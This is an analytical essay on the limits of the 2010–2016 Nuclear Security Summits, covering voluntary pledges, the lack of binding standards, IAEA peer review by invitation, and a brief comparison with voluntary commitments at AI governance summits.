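# Voluntary Commitments and the Exclusion of Military Materials as Limits of the Nuclear Security Summits

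## The summits and the materials they were meant to secure

The Nuclear Security Summits were four meetings held between 2010 and 2016, at which leaders of about fifty countries tried to make it harder for terrorists to obtain the material for a nuclear bomb. US President Barack Obama started the series and hosted the first and last meetings. Nuclear security means protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. It is distinct from nuclear safety, which concerns accidents.

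### Why the material is the hard part

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent U-238 and less than 1 per cent U-235, the isotope that can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment plants raise the share of U-235. Uranium containing 20 per cent or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU) and can serve as the core of a bomb. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, which is too little for a bomb. Plutonium, the other bomb material, hardly occurs in nature. It builds up in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a chemical plant must dissolve the used fuel to extract it. HEU and this separated plutonium are together called weapons-usable material.

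Making either material requires an industry. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar at Harvard, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony on openparliament.ca that over 90 per cent of the work and money in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the first bombs, went into producing the material rather than designing and building the weapon. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) says the necessary plants are beyond the reach of any non-state group, but that a group that already had HEU might find the expertise for a crude device.

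The committee cites 25 kilograms of HEU or 8 kilograms of separated plutonium as enough for one device, against world stocks in 2022 of roughly 1,250 tonnes of HEU and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium. One bomb's worth of HEU is about a fifty-thousandth of the total, and smugglers can hide it well enough that police are unlikely to find it after a theft. Terrorists who want a bomb must steal or buy the material from someone who already has it, which is why so much of the effort against nuclear terrorism goes into guarding, reducing and counting existing stocks.

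Governments took some time to treat this as a matter for presidents. *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016), a review by a former US nuclear security official, recounts what American intelligence analysts concluded in 1986. They judged that sophisticated terrorists could probably set off a device if they got the material, but were unlikely to want to, since mass killing would cost them their sympathisers. That second judgement became hard to maintain after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and reports that Osama bin Laden had talked with a Pakistani nuclear scientist about how al-Qaeda might acquire nuclear weapons. Loukianova's 2015 article, *Improving Nuclear Security*, offers some evidence of leakage, citing sixteen confirmed incidents of HEU or plutonium in illegal possession between 1993 and 2013. She also notes that nobody had yet carried out an act of nuclear terrorism.

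Most of this material belongs to military programmes, but civilians use both HEU and plutonium. HEU fuels research reactors and is used to produce medical isotopes. The United States and the Soviet Union spread it around the world by selling research reactors abroad. Five countries (China, France, India, Japan and Russia) have chosen to use plutonium in fuel for power reactors. In the early 1990s, according to Loukianova, more than fifty states held over a kilogram of HEU or weapons-usable plutonium. By 2015 the number was down to twenty-five, and the National Academies put it at twenty-two in 2024. Countries leave this group by shipping the material back to its supplier, blending HEU down to low-enriched uranium (LEU), or converting reactors to run on LEU. Governments promised such steps at every summit, along with many others on topics such as smuggling, staff training and national laws.

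### Who has to protect it

Legal responsibility for protecting nuclear material rests with the state that holds it, as Loukianova explains, although the daily work involves facility staff, national regulators, and the police and customs services of neighbouring countries. No international force guards nuclear stores. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, inspects civilian nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons, publishes advice on how to protect it, and sends expert reviewers to states that ask for them. It cannot order a government to post more guards.

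States have a practical reason to control nuclear security themselves, because details of fences, alarms and guard rosters would help a thief. But someone could steal material in one country, smuggle it through a second and use it in a third, so every state has an interest in how well the others protect their material.

Nine states hold nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five of them as nuclear-armed (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), while India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty (Davenport, *Nuclear Disarmament Summits*, 2024). The ninth, North Korea, joined and later withdrew.

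Some international rules existed before the summits. The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) covered the protection of material in international transport. In 2005 its parties agreed to an amendment extending it to civilian material and facilities within their own countries, but by 2009 too few had ratified the amendment for it to take effect. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to keep weapons of mass destruction and related materials from non-state actors. Countries also cooperated in less formal groups, including the Global Partnership, through which the G8 countries and others paid for security projects abroad, and the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which ran joint exercises and training.

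### The four meetings

In a speech in Prague on 5 April 2009, Obama announced an effort to "secure all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within four years", and said that the United States would host a summit within the next year to start it. According to Tobey, the four-year target came from Bunn and a colleague, Anthony Wier. In 2010 the leaders joined Obama's call in their joint statement, the *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (White House, 2010), but they did not define "vulnerable".

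A summit was an odd way to handle a technical subject that few heads of government knew anything about. Tobey, drawing on an American official who attended all four summits, gives several reasons for the choice. Negotiating a treaty or revising formal international standards takes years, but a summit could bring improvements within months. Many projects, such as reactor conversions, were nearly ready and waiting for a signature, and a fixed date tended to get them signed. Gary Samore, who ran the process in Obama's first term, called the summit an "action forcing event". Leaders also wanted to be seen with Obama, who was then very popular abroad, and did not want to arrive with nothing to announce.

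| Summit | Dates | Countries | International organisations | New kinds of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 12–13 April 2010 | 47 | UN, IAEA, European Union | Communiqué, Work Plan, national pledges |
| Seoul | 26–27 March 2012 | 53 | The same three and Interpol | Gift baskets |
| The Hague | 24–25 March 2014 | 53 | The same four | None |
| Washington | 31 March–1 April 2016 | 52 | The same four | Action plans for five institutions |

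The dates and numbers come from *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, an overview by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. In 2010, 38 of the 47 countries sent their head of state or government, according to the same overview. The American hosts chose the guests. Diehl and Humphrey report in *The April 2010 Nuclear Security Summit* that the hosts wanted a spread of regions and a mix of large and small nuclear programmes, with and without weapons. The hosts left out Iran, North Korea and Syria as countries in breach of their international obligations. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea came, including the three outside the NPT. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, cancelled at short notice, reportedly to avoid questions about his country's arsenal, and sent a deputy.

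The agenda widened at Seoul. South Korea held no weapons-usable material and was interested in radioactive sources, the materials in hospitals and industry that could go into a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactivity with ordinary explosives but produces no nuclear explosion. The Fukushima accident a year earlier also brought the overlap between safety and security into the discussions, since a saboteur might try to cause deliberately what the tsunami had caused there. At The Hague, the Dutch hosts concentrated on how states could strengthen their security arrangements and show others that they had done so. They also had the leaders play through a scenario involving a radioactive device.

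Russia, the largest holder of weapons-usable material, stayed away from the 2016 summit. In *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kile summarises Russia's official objection that small groups of states, backed by the hosts, were using the summits to write guidelines that international organisations with far larger memberships would then have to follow. Kile also points to the general decline in Russia's relations with the United States, while Loukianova thinks the crisis over Ukraine is the more likely explanation.

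### What the summits produced

The leaders themselves negotiated very little. About fifty delegations attended, so ten minutes of speech from each would have taken more than eight hours. Each government therefore appointed a senior official, called a "sherpa", and the sherpas and their deputies settled the texts in the months before each summit.

Their main joint product was the communiqué, a statement that all participants adopted by consensus. One government's refusal could hold up a sentence, so the communiqués stayed general. In 2010 the leaders reaffirmed the "fundamental responsibility of States" for the security of all nuclear material, agreed that HEU and separated plutonium need special precautions, and encouraged the conversion of reactors from HEU to LEU where this was technically and economically feasible. The Seoul text was somewhat more pointed. It encouraged states in a position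 to do so to announce by the end of 2013 what they would do to minimise HEU, and the leaders hoped to see the CPPNM amendment in force by 2014. (It came into force in May 2016, a few weeks after the last summit.)

Only the first summit also had a Work Plan, a longer list of steps under the communiqué's broad aims. In the White House's *Work Plan of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit*, participants agreed, among other things, to speed up ratification of the CPPNM amendment, help other states carry out Resolution 1540, consider keeping material at fewer sites, and train security staff. The plan was a political commitment, a public promise by governments that creates no legal duty, and they were to carry it out voluntarily.

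National pledges went further than either text, since a government needed nobody's consent to promise something about its own reactors. Officials called them "house gifts", after the present a guest brings to a host. The Arms Control Association counts 67 of them from 30 countries in 2010; the summit's own website lists over 70 from 32. Ukraine promised to give up all its HEU, and agreed to ship about 236 pounds of it to Russia by the end of 2012. Canada offered to pay for removing HEU from Mexico and Vietnam. Norway promised the IAEA's nuclear security fund $3.3 million over four years. At later summits, governments wrote their own reports on what they had done about earlier pledges. All 53 countries made at least one national pledge during the series.

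From 2012, groups of states also made joint pledges, which became known as "gift baskets". One or more governments would draft a statement on a particular problem, such as smuggling or transport security, and invite others to sign. A reluctant state could stay out without blocking the rest. In 2012 and 2014 the groups ranged from three states to 35, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Keeping tabs on nuclear security commitments*. There were 13 gift baskets at Seoul and 14 at The Hague. For 2016 the Arms Control Association counts 21 and Kile counts 18, but Kile lists nine further joint statements separately, so the two probably classify the same documents differently.

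In the 2014 gift basket most relevant here, thirty-five states promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations and to host reviews by outside experts. The IAEA later circulated the text to all its members as INFCIRC/869, an "information circular" that any of them could join. China and India joined in 2016.

At the last summit, the leaders had to plan for the work to continue after the summits ended. They adopted action plans in support of the UN, the IAEA, Interpol, the Global Initiative and the Global Partnership. The plans contain 137 specific steps, such as regular ministerial meetings at the IAEA and more sharing of police information on smuggling through Interpol. In the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016), the participating states resolved to carry out the plans as members of each institution, again on a voluntary basis, and did not claim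 to bind the institutions or their other members. Forty states also set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group, whose officials would continue to meet every year.

### The three criticisms

Hardly anyone disputes that the summits achieved something. The White House (2016) cited the removal or downblending of material from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries. The usual criticisms concern what participants were never asked to do.

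- They set no binding standard. No participant took on a legal duty specific enough that an outsider could say whether the state was meeting it.
- They required no peer review, which is an assessment of a state's or an operator's arrangements by experts from others. A state could invite reviewers, but it did not have to.
- They did not cover military materials, meaning weapons-usable material outside civilian programmes, whether soldiers or civilians guard it. This is roughly four-fifths of the world's stock. The leaders did affirm in 2010 and again in 2016 that states must protect the material in nuclear weapons too, and the complaint is that they attached no specific measures to it.

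Tobey lists the missing standards and the military stocks among the gaps that remained after the last summit. Before that summit, Loukianova wanted the leaders to finish with an agreement on standards and on the acceptance of peer review. These criticisms concern the limit on what the summits could achieve, given the form and scope of their agreements, even if every participant kept every promise.

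Governments have held summits on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, and the promises made there are also mostly voluntary. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, pledged to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect them against theft and publish frameworks for handling severe risks, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Scholars often compare the two fields. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. It remains an open question whether voluntary pledges and the exclusion of military and national-security uses limit what the AI summits can achieve in the same way.

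## Voluntary commitments and binding standards

Critics who call the summit pledges voluntary may mean that governments had no legal duty to keep them, that the pledges were too vague for anyone to tell whether they had been kept, or that nobody checked. It helps to separate these complaints before asking which apply to the summits, because a pledge can be legally binding but vague, or clear but unchecked.

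Legal force affects how a government enters and leaves a commitment. Joining a treaty often requires new domestic laws, which outlast the government that signed it. Leaving also takes formal steps. Under the 1979 CPPNM, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a party must give 180 days' notice to withdraw. Parties can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out of that procedure. A political commitment carries none of these requirements or procedures, and a new government can drop it without giving notice.

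A promise can be specific without having legal force. At the 2014 summit, Japan promised to remove all the bomb material from one research site, the Fast Critical Assembly at Tokai-mura. *International Policy Responses and Future Prospects*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, puts the amounts at 331 kilograms of plutonium and 214.5 kilograms of HEU. Two years later, Japan and the United States announced that they had finished removing it, according to *A New Era for Nuclear Security* (Malin and Roth, 2016).

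Removal is also easy to check, since the American government took part and knew whether it had happened. Guarding is harder to check, because even if a state promised a precise number of guards on every shift at a plutonium store, outsiders would need someone with access to the site to find out whether the guards were there.

### The wording of the summit texts

In the opening paragraph of the 2010 Work Plan, the states that adopted it described it as "a political commitment" to carry out "applicable portions" "on a voluntary basis", consistent with their national laws (the text is on the White House website). A reluctant government could therefore argue that it had no legal duty to act, that it had not volunteered, that the portion in question did not apply to it, or that its own law prevented it from acting. In the communiqué of the same day, also published by the White House, the leaders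 described the plan as "guidance".

How much each item in the plan requires depends mostly on its verb. States with research reactors that run on HEU "will consider, where appropriate" converting them to LEU. A government could keep this promise by considering conversion and deciding against it. On separated plutonium, states will "continue to exercise particular care", which assumes that they were already careful. The firmest items are on national regulation, where states "will establish and maintain effective national nuclear security regulations" and will pursue their enforcement "as a matter of priority". An outsider could at least find out whether a country had such regulations, but each state would judge for itself whether they were effective and when they needed revising.

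One clause of the plan came close to a stronger commitment. It mentioned every state's existing duty under Resolution 1540 to give nuclear material "appropriate effective" protection in the same sentence as INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection. If the leaders had declared that they would treat the recommendations as the meaning of "appropriate effective", they would have made that duty more specific without negotiating a treaty, though only for themselves and only as a public statement of how they read it. Instead, they agreed to "recognize the importance" of evaluating and improving their systems with these documents in view.

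The wording on voluntary action barely changed over six years of summits. In the Obama administration's *Joint Statement—Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016), the leaders again resolved to act "on a voluntary basis and consistent with national laws", and said that the new action plans reflected their "political will". They also treated openness as optional, observing that security measures build confidence in other countries "where we choose to take such steps visibly". Reif and Horner (2016) reported in *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*, an article in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, that the Harvard scholar Bunn found "no firm new nuclear security commitments" in the document.

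The joint texts therefore lacked all three properties. The national pledges also lacked legal force, but many were very specific, such as Japan's and Ukraine's promises to give up their HEU. The consensus rule is thus a more likely reason for the communiqués' vagueness than their voluntary status.

### What existing law requires

A defender of the summits could reply that binding standards already existed elsewhere. The table shows how far that is true. "Outside check" means that someone other than the state itself checks how it protects its nuclear material.

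| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires by way of protection | Material covered | Outside check | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPNM (1979) | Its parties | Set levels of protection, for international transport only | Civilian | None, though exporters must obtain assurances | 152 (April 2016) |
| CPPNM amendment (2005) | Its parties | A national protection regime based on twelve general principles | Civilian | None required | 138 (April 2025) |
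| Nuclear terrorism convention, ICSANT (2005) | Its parties | "Every effort" to adopt appropriate measures; the main duties concern criminal law | All | None required | 103 (April 2016) |
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | All states | "Appropriate effective" protection, undefined | All | States report to a UN committee that cannot monitor them | All states |
| INFCIRC/225/Rev.5 | Nobody | The most detailed recommendations of the group | Civilian | Only if a state invites reviewers | None |
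| Summit communiqués and Work Plan | Nobody | Mostly general aims | All in principle, mainly civilian in practice | None required | None (47 to 53 countries took part) |

Resolution 1540 has the widest reach. The Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council impose duties on states that never agreed to them. The day after the first summit, Ford (2010) argued that the resolution had in some sense achieved "vastly more" than the summit, because it was "actually a law" and the Work Plan was not. He conceded, however, that legal requirements are "only as good as parties' willingness to act upon them". The Council also did not define the "appropriate effective" measures it requires, so two countries with very different guards and fences can both claim to comply. States must report on what they have done, but NTI notes that the reporting requirements are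 unclear and that the committee receiving the reports lacks the resources to monitor states.

The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (ICSANT) deals mainly with criminalizing and prosecuting nuclear terrorism. According to NTI, Russia proposed the first draft in the 1990s because it saw gaps in the CPPNM, particularly over how states should stop an attack in progress and deal with its effects. Parties must make it a crime to possess radioactive material with intent to kill, to use or threaten to use it, or to attack a nuclear facility so as to release it. They must either prosecute suspects or extradite them. Only one article covers protecting the material itself. Under it, parties "shall make every effort to adopt appropriate measures", taking the IAEA's recommendations into account, but this wording is too vague for outsiders to judge whether a party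 has complied.

The oldest treaty in the table, the 1979 CPPNM, is also the most exact. An annex sets levels of protection by category of material. While material of the most dangerous category is in storage during an international shipment, it must be kept in a guarded, fenced area open only to people whose trustworthiness the authorities have established, and the guards must be in close contact with response forces. While the material is being moved, escorts must keep it under constant surveillance. A party may not export nuclear material until it has received assurances that these levels will apply on the journey. Binding and fairly specific rules on nuclear security are therefore possible, since states agreed to these more than forty years ago, but the rules stop applying when the shipment arrives.

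The 2005 amendment did not extend the annex to domestic material and facilities. It requires each party to set up an "appropriate" protection regime to prevent theft and sabotage, recover stolen material and limit the damage from sabotage. Each party must also have a legal framework and a competent authority to apply it, and must follow twelve Fundamental Principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Under these principles a state should, for example, base its protection on its own current assessment of the threat, use several layers of defence, inspect its own facilities and punish operators who break the rules. A party can exempt material that it "reasonably decides" does not need this protection. An outsider could easily establish that a party had no regulator, but would struggle to show that its threat assessment was too relaxed.

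Cooperation under the amended treaty is also mostly optional. Kenneth Brill and John Bernhard, former American and Danish ambassadors to the IAEA, call it "purely voluntary" in *Shaping the Future* (2024) and point out that no party has to ask the agency to assess how it applies the principles. Parties must send the IAEA their laws and regulations, but Herbach and Pitts-Kiefer (2015) found that they had made little use of this procedure.

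Governments have to look for detail in INFCIRC/225, a set of recommendations that the IAEA first issued in 1972 and has revised five times. Herbach and Pitts-Kiefer argue that the amendment firmly ties these recommendations to the treaty, because the new preamble refers to them and the IAEA designed the fifth revision to help states implement the amendment. This seems to me to overstate the preamble, in which the parties recognise only that such recommendations "can provide guidance".

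The practical effect is uneven. According to Malin and Roth, at least six countries still had no armed guards at their nuclear facilities in 2016, after four summits: Argentina, Brazil, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden. This did not breach the amendment, whose twelve principles do not mention armed guards. Nobody has the authority to decide whether these countries were giving their material the "appropriate effective" protection required by Resolution 1540.

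### The case for a binding convention

Herbach and Pitts-Kiefer considered the lack of comprehensive standards "that all states must follow" one of the major gaps remaining in 2015. Trevor Findlay, an associate of Harvard's Belfer Center, thought the last summit had missed a chance to close it. Reif and Horner report that he considered the action plan for the IAEA "more wish list than action plan" and thought the leaders could have proposed making the agency's voluntary recommendations binding over time.

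The most developed proposal came from the Nuclear Security Governance Experts Group, an international group of specialists from several sectors. Its *Creating a Legacy for the Nuclear Security Summits* (2014) credited the summits with speeding up removals of material and strengthening national laws, but criticised them for neglecting the governance problems that allow "weak links" to persist. Some of the group's members had already begun drafting a treaty. They presented the model text, the International Convention on Nuclear Security, in Washington on 24 March 2015, at an event held by the Asan Institute for Policy Studies (2015), a South Korean research institute, and two American organisations.

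Two of the drafters explain the text in Brill and Bernhard (2015), in *A Convention on Nuclear Security*. States that joined would have taken on these duties:

- They would have to meet the standards in an annex, copied from a 2013 IAEA publication on the essential elements of a national nuclear security regime. The agency's members had already endorsed these in 2012, as a political matter.
- They would report on how they carried out the convention and submit to regular reviews, under procedures that protected sensitive information.
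- They would meet as a conference of the parties within 18 months of the convention's entry into force, and then at least every three years. The conference could identify gaps and fill them with further agreements, called protocols.

The convention would have covered both nuclear and other radioactive materials, but non-civilian stocks only "to the extent possible". It needed just 22 ratifications to take effect. The drafters decided against attaching the existing treaties because a country might belong to only some of them, which could create "a labyrinth of obligations" and deter governments.

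Brill and Bernhard argue for binding standards on the grounds that weak security in one country endangers others. International law already recognises that a state should not let activities on its territory seriously harm its neighbours, and governments accepted a binding convention on nuclear safety in 1994. Brill and Bernhard find it illogical to treat security differently, because sabotage can cause the same release of radiation as an accident. They also argue from reciprocity, since a government that accepts a burden benefits from others accepting it too. They write that under voluntary arrangements states do "only what they wish, not necessarily what needs to be done".

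Of the three missing properties, the convention would have supplied legal force and a regular process of reports and reviews, the latter a real addition to the amendment. It would have been less specific than the word "standards" suggests. The annex came from the IAEA's most general security document, on which the agency bases its more detailed recommendations, so a party would still have had wide latitude over guards and fences. The drafters accepted this, assuming that many states were not ready for a large number of new duties, and left the details to later protocols.

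### The replies from the White House and the industry

In an email of 12 February 2016 to *Arms Control Today*, which Reif and Horner quote, a senior White House official gave two reasons for not pursuing binding standards at the last summit. The CPPNM amendment was still not in force after more than ten years, and only a fraction of the IAEA's members had endorsed INFCIRC/869, the 2014 pledge to meet the intent of the agency's voluntary guidelines. The official concluded that there was "not adequate support within the IAEA to create legally binding standards at this time".

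The amendment's history supports the first point. Experts convened by the IAEA's director general raised the idea in 1998, according to Herbach and Pitts-Kiefer. Another meeting of experts concluded in May 2001 that there was "a clear need" to strengthen the regime, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. The parties adopted the text in July 2005, and two-thirds of them then had to ratify it. Meanwhile, new countries kept joining the original convention, and each one that didn't also ratify the amendment made two-thirds harder to reach. Nicaragua's ratification in April 2016 brought the total to 102 of 152, which was enough. It had taken about eighteen years from the first suggestion to turn a set of general principles into law.

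But the United States was one of the countries holding it up. Congress was slow to pass the necessary legislation, so the United States did not ratify until 31 July 2015, more than five years after Obama and the other summit participants had promised in the Work Plan to accelerate ratification. Since some of the delay was ordinary legislative slowness, it shows less about hostility to binding rules than the official implied.

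The second point is also weaker than it seems. Thirty-five of the 53 countries at the 2014 summit, about two-thirds, signed the pledge there, and the IAEA's other members could join only after the agency circulated it that October. The draft convention needed 22 ratifications and did not need the approval of the IAEA's membership. Brill and Bernhard named the 35 as the likely leaders of a negotiation. They had in mind the treaties that protect the ozone layer, which a fairly small group of states negotiated and nearly every country later joined. The official's answer applies better to a proposal for agency-wide standards than to this one. Still, a pledge to "meet the intent" of some guidelines commits a government to much less than a treaty does, and it is impossible to know how many of the 35 would have ratified one.

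Some in the industry were cautious for more practical reasons. John Barrett, the head of the Canadian Nuclear Association, told an industry meeting held alongside the 2016 summit that mandatory standards might be "too much too soon". He added in an interview with *Arms Control Today* that such standards often do not fit some countries' legal systems, and so might take time to develop. He suggested that willing companies could start by agreeing on higher standards among themselves, or that the industry could set benchmarks. A company that did not follow these would have to answer "If not that, then what are you doing" to reach the same goal. Outsiders could also put that question to companies, though a company might not reply.

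Roger Howsley, who ran a training body for practitioners called the World Institute for Nuclear Security, wanted company boards to treat security as "a strategic issue" and not merely comply with regulations. Although he was not arguing against binding rules, his concern applies to them, because a company that aims only to satisfy an inspector may do no more than the rules require.

### Whether states would have accepted more

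A host who insisted on binding standards could have got more from the summits if their voluntary form caused the weak result, but not if the voluntary wording only reflected states' unwillingness to be bound. Nobody put a binding text to the leaders, so the evidence has to come from what governments did elsewhere.

A conference in Vienna on 9 February 2015, six weeks before the experts presented their draft, offers a good comparison. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) describes the meeting, which was called to consider a Swiss proposal to add a paragraph to the Convention on Nuclear Safety on the objectives that the design and construction of nuclear power plants must meet. Conditions were about as favourable as they could be, since the treaty already existed, nuclear safety is less secret than nuclear security, and the Fukushima accident was only four years old. Yet states that had accepted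 the binding convention two decades earlier did not reach consensus on adding one more specific duty to it. Seventy-two countries instead declared their intention to keep improving safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* (2015).

In the instruments in the table, states accepted only general legal duties to protect material at home and kept detailed standards voluntary. The annex on international transport is the exception. I suspect it was easier to agree on because a shipment passes through other countries, which have an obvious right to know how it will travel. Some governments refused detailed standards even when they were voluntary. Russia and Pakistan, for example, declined to sign the 2014 pledge.

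For these reasons, the summits probably could not have produced a standard that was binding, specific and accepted by every participant. If the hosts had insisted on one, they would probably have got another text as general as the amendment, some years later. Malin and Roth regretted that there was "still no global standard", but thought a binding one "out of reach for the present". They were prepared to give up legal force to get specificity, and recommended that like-minded states pledge to adopt a detailed list of measures, including well-armed guards on site, protection against insiders and realistic mock attacks, and then invite others to join.

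Nobody tried a binding treaty among fewer states, and the summits' leaders can fairly take some of the blame. They had a group of 35 governments that had gone further than the rest, and they had a draft treaty a year before the last summit. Such a treaty would have had a serious weakness, since it would not have bound Russia or Pakistan unless they chose to join. Only the Security Council can bind states without their consent, and in 2004 it imposed a duty on them but did not define what the duty required.

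The voluntary process also encouraged states to ratify binding agreements. In mid-September 2015 the amendment still needed fourteen more ratifications, and it had them by 8 April 2016, a week after the last summit closed. The approach of a final meeting probably prompted governments to act. Over the next nine years, only about 36 more states joined. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* lists 138 parties as of April 2025 (it prints 127 beside that figure, apparently left over from an earlier edition). Some slowing was to be expected, since the keenest governments had joined first, but it is consistent with the view that the summits had encouraged ratification. ICSANT ratifications also rose, from 67 in 2010, by the Stanley Center's count, to 103 in 2016.

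Brill and Bernhard had hoped their convention would be in force by 2020, but it was not. In their 2024 paper, they instead proposed that parties to the amended CPPNM submit country reports and meet between review conferences to discuss whether the treaty was still adequate.

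## Peer review by invitation

A security standard reassures other countries only if someone outside a state's government can find out whether the state meets it. Summit participants encouraged peer review for this purpose, but only at the invitation of the state being reviewed.

Peer reviewers from other countries or companies compare a state's or an operator's arrangements with agreed guidance and suggest improvements. Inspectors have more power. The IAEA's inspectors of civilian material work in most countries under agreements that oblige the state to let them in, and a national regulator can usually punish an operator that fails an inspection. In a self-assessment, the state or operator checks its own arrangements. In self-reporting, a government tells others what it has done, as many did in their progress reports to the later summits, and the others learn only what it chose to include.

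### How an IPPAS mission works

The main peer review in nuclear security is the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which the IAEA set up in 1995 after a series of smuggling cases. The agency finished the 112th IPPAS mission, the first in Pakistan, on 9 October 2026, according to the Daily Excelsior's *Pakistan has 'robust' nuclear security regime*.

A mission begins with a formal request from the government. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) include a model letter for this request. Preparation can take a long time. In September 2024, the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority held a three-day workshop to prepare for its mission, two years before the reviewers arrived.

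The government and the agency then agree on what the mission will cover, choosing from five modules: the national system of laws and regulation, individual nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive sources and computer security. The agency is developing a sixth, on accounting for nuclear material. Three or four months before the visit, the two sides meet to decide which sites the team will see and whom it will interview. A government can therefore offer a less sensitive site as its example.

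The IAEA selects the team, but the host sees each candidate's credentials and must approve every member. *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016) puts the usual team size at five to nine experts. The seven people who went to Pakistan were a Moroccan former regulator, experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia, and two IAEA staff members. A host can refuse reviewers to protect itself against spies, but it could also do so to keep out a demanding critic.

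The visit normally lasts ten working days. The reviewers read laws and regulations beforehand, then interview officials and site staff and watch security measures in use. The host decides how much sensitive information to give them. The IAEA's guidelines acknowledge that a team may lack the time or access to see two things in particular:

- the design basis threat, which is the state's official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat;
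- the figures for how long the barriers would delay an intruder and how soon armed help would arrive.

Without this information, reviewers cannot judge whether the guards would reach an intruder in time. They look instead at how the state and the operator test their own protection. The IAEA accordingly describes a mission as an assessment and an exchange of experience, and "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards".

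At the end, the team writes up its advice under three headings. Recommendations are improvements that the host should make, based on the CPPNM, its amendment and the agency's higher-level guidance. Suggestions are optional refinements. Good practices are arrangements that other countries might copy. The host discusses the draft and its wording with the team, then has about four weeks after the closing meeting to comment further.

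Only two copies of the final report exist, one for the host and one that the IAEA keeps under its highest level of confidentiality. The agency will not show any of it to a third party, such as a worried neighbouring state, without the host government's permission.

A government faces no penalty for ignoring the advice. The IAEA "strongly" encourages it to carry out the recommendations but leaves the decision to the national authorities. Reviewers return to check progress only if the state invites them. When the agency published the guidelines, it had carried out 63 missions in 40 countries. Fifteen of these were follow-ups, so most host countries had not had one.

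The public learned little from the mission to Pakistan. The IAEA said that the country had a "robust" nuclear security regime and had implemented it appropriately at the facility the team visited. ABC Color's *El OIEA evalúa por primera vez la seguridad nuclear de Pakistán* (2026) reported that the agency did not publish its recommendations. The facility was a Karachi power station that had closed in 2021 and still stored used fuel, so the findings are weak evidence about security at the sites where Pakistan keeps material that could be used directly in a bomb.

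The Pakistani authorities may still have learned a good deal, since a confidential report can be franker than a public one. The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) credits the missions with "tangible improvements" around the world. That is plausible, but the agency is judging its own service, and outsiders cannot compare the reports with what the hosts did afterwards.

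### The 2014 pledge to host reviews

INFCIRC/869, the joint pledge of 2014, was the closest the summits came to a duty of review. Herbach (2014), in *The Nuclear Security Implementation Initiative*, reprints its four commitments. Each state promised to:

1. subscribe to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fundamentals, its most general principles on the subject;
2. "meet the intent" of the agency's recommendations on nuclear material, on radioactive material, and on material that has escaped regulatory control;
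3. keep improving its security by assessing itself, hosting peer reviews "periodically" and acting on the reviewers' recommendations;
4. ensure that the managers and staff responsible for security are "demonstrably competent".

The states also said they intended to take at least one further step from a list that included lending experts for IPPAS missions and improving cooperation with nearby countries. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, called the guidelines behind the pledge the "closest thing we have to international standards for nuclear security".

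The phrase "meet the intent" weakens the second commitment considerably. The recommendations are meant to help states set up and maintain an effective security regime. As Herbach observes, a government that considers its own regime sufficient could say it had met this intent, and nobody is responsible for challenging that claim. A promise to follow the recommendations themselves would have been much easier to test. For instance, INFCIRC/225 recommends a permanently staffed central alarm station at sites with the most dangerous material, and a visitor can see whether a site has one.

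"Periodically" has a similar weakness, because the pledge sets no interval. Two visits fifteen years apart would arguably satisfy it. Herbach reads the word together with the promise to act on recommendations, and concludes that states seem to intend regular follow-up missions. This reading is sensible, but a government could reject it without breaking any explicit term. The pledge also mentions IPPAS only as an example, so a state could host a different kind of review.

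The promise to act on recommendations goes further than the IPPAS guidelines, under which a host may ignore the advice. A state that signed the pledge has publicly given up some of that freedom. But the recommendations are secret, so other governments cannot tell whether a state has acted on them. They can usually find out whether a mission took place, because the IAEA announces it. Herbach considered hosting reviews one of the most easily measured parts of the pledge.

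The 35 original signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel. Jordan became the 36th subscriber in November 2015, and the first to join outside the summits, according to the White House's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*. China and India followed in 2016, but Russia and Pakistan had not joined by then. Switzerland subscribed in February 2020, bringing the total to at least 39 of the IAEA's roughly 180 members. The exact current number is hard to establish because the page for the circular, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014), lists the original 35 and Switzerland but not Jordan, China or India.

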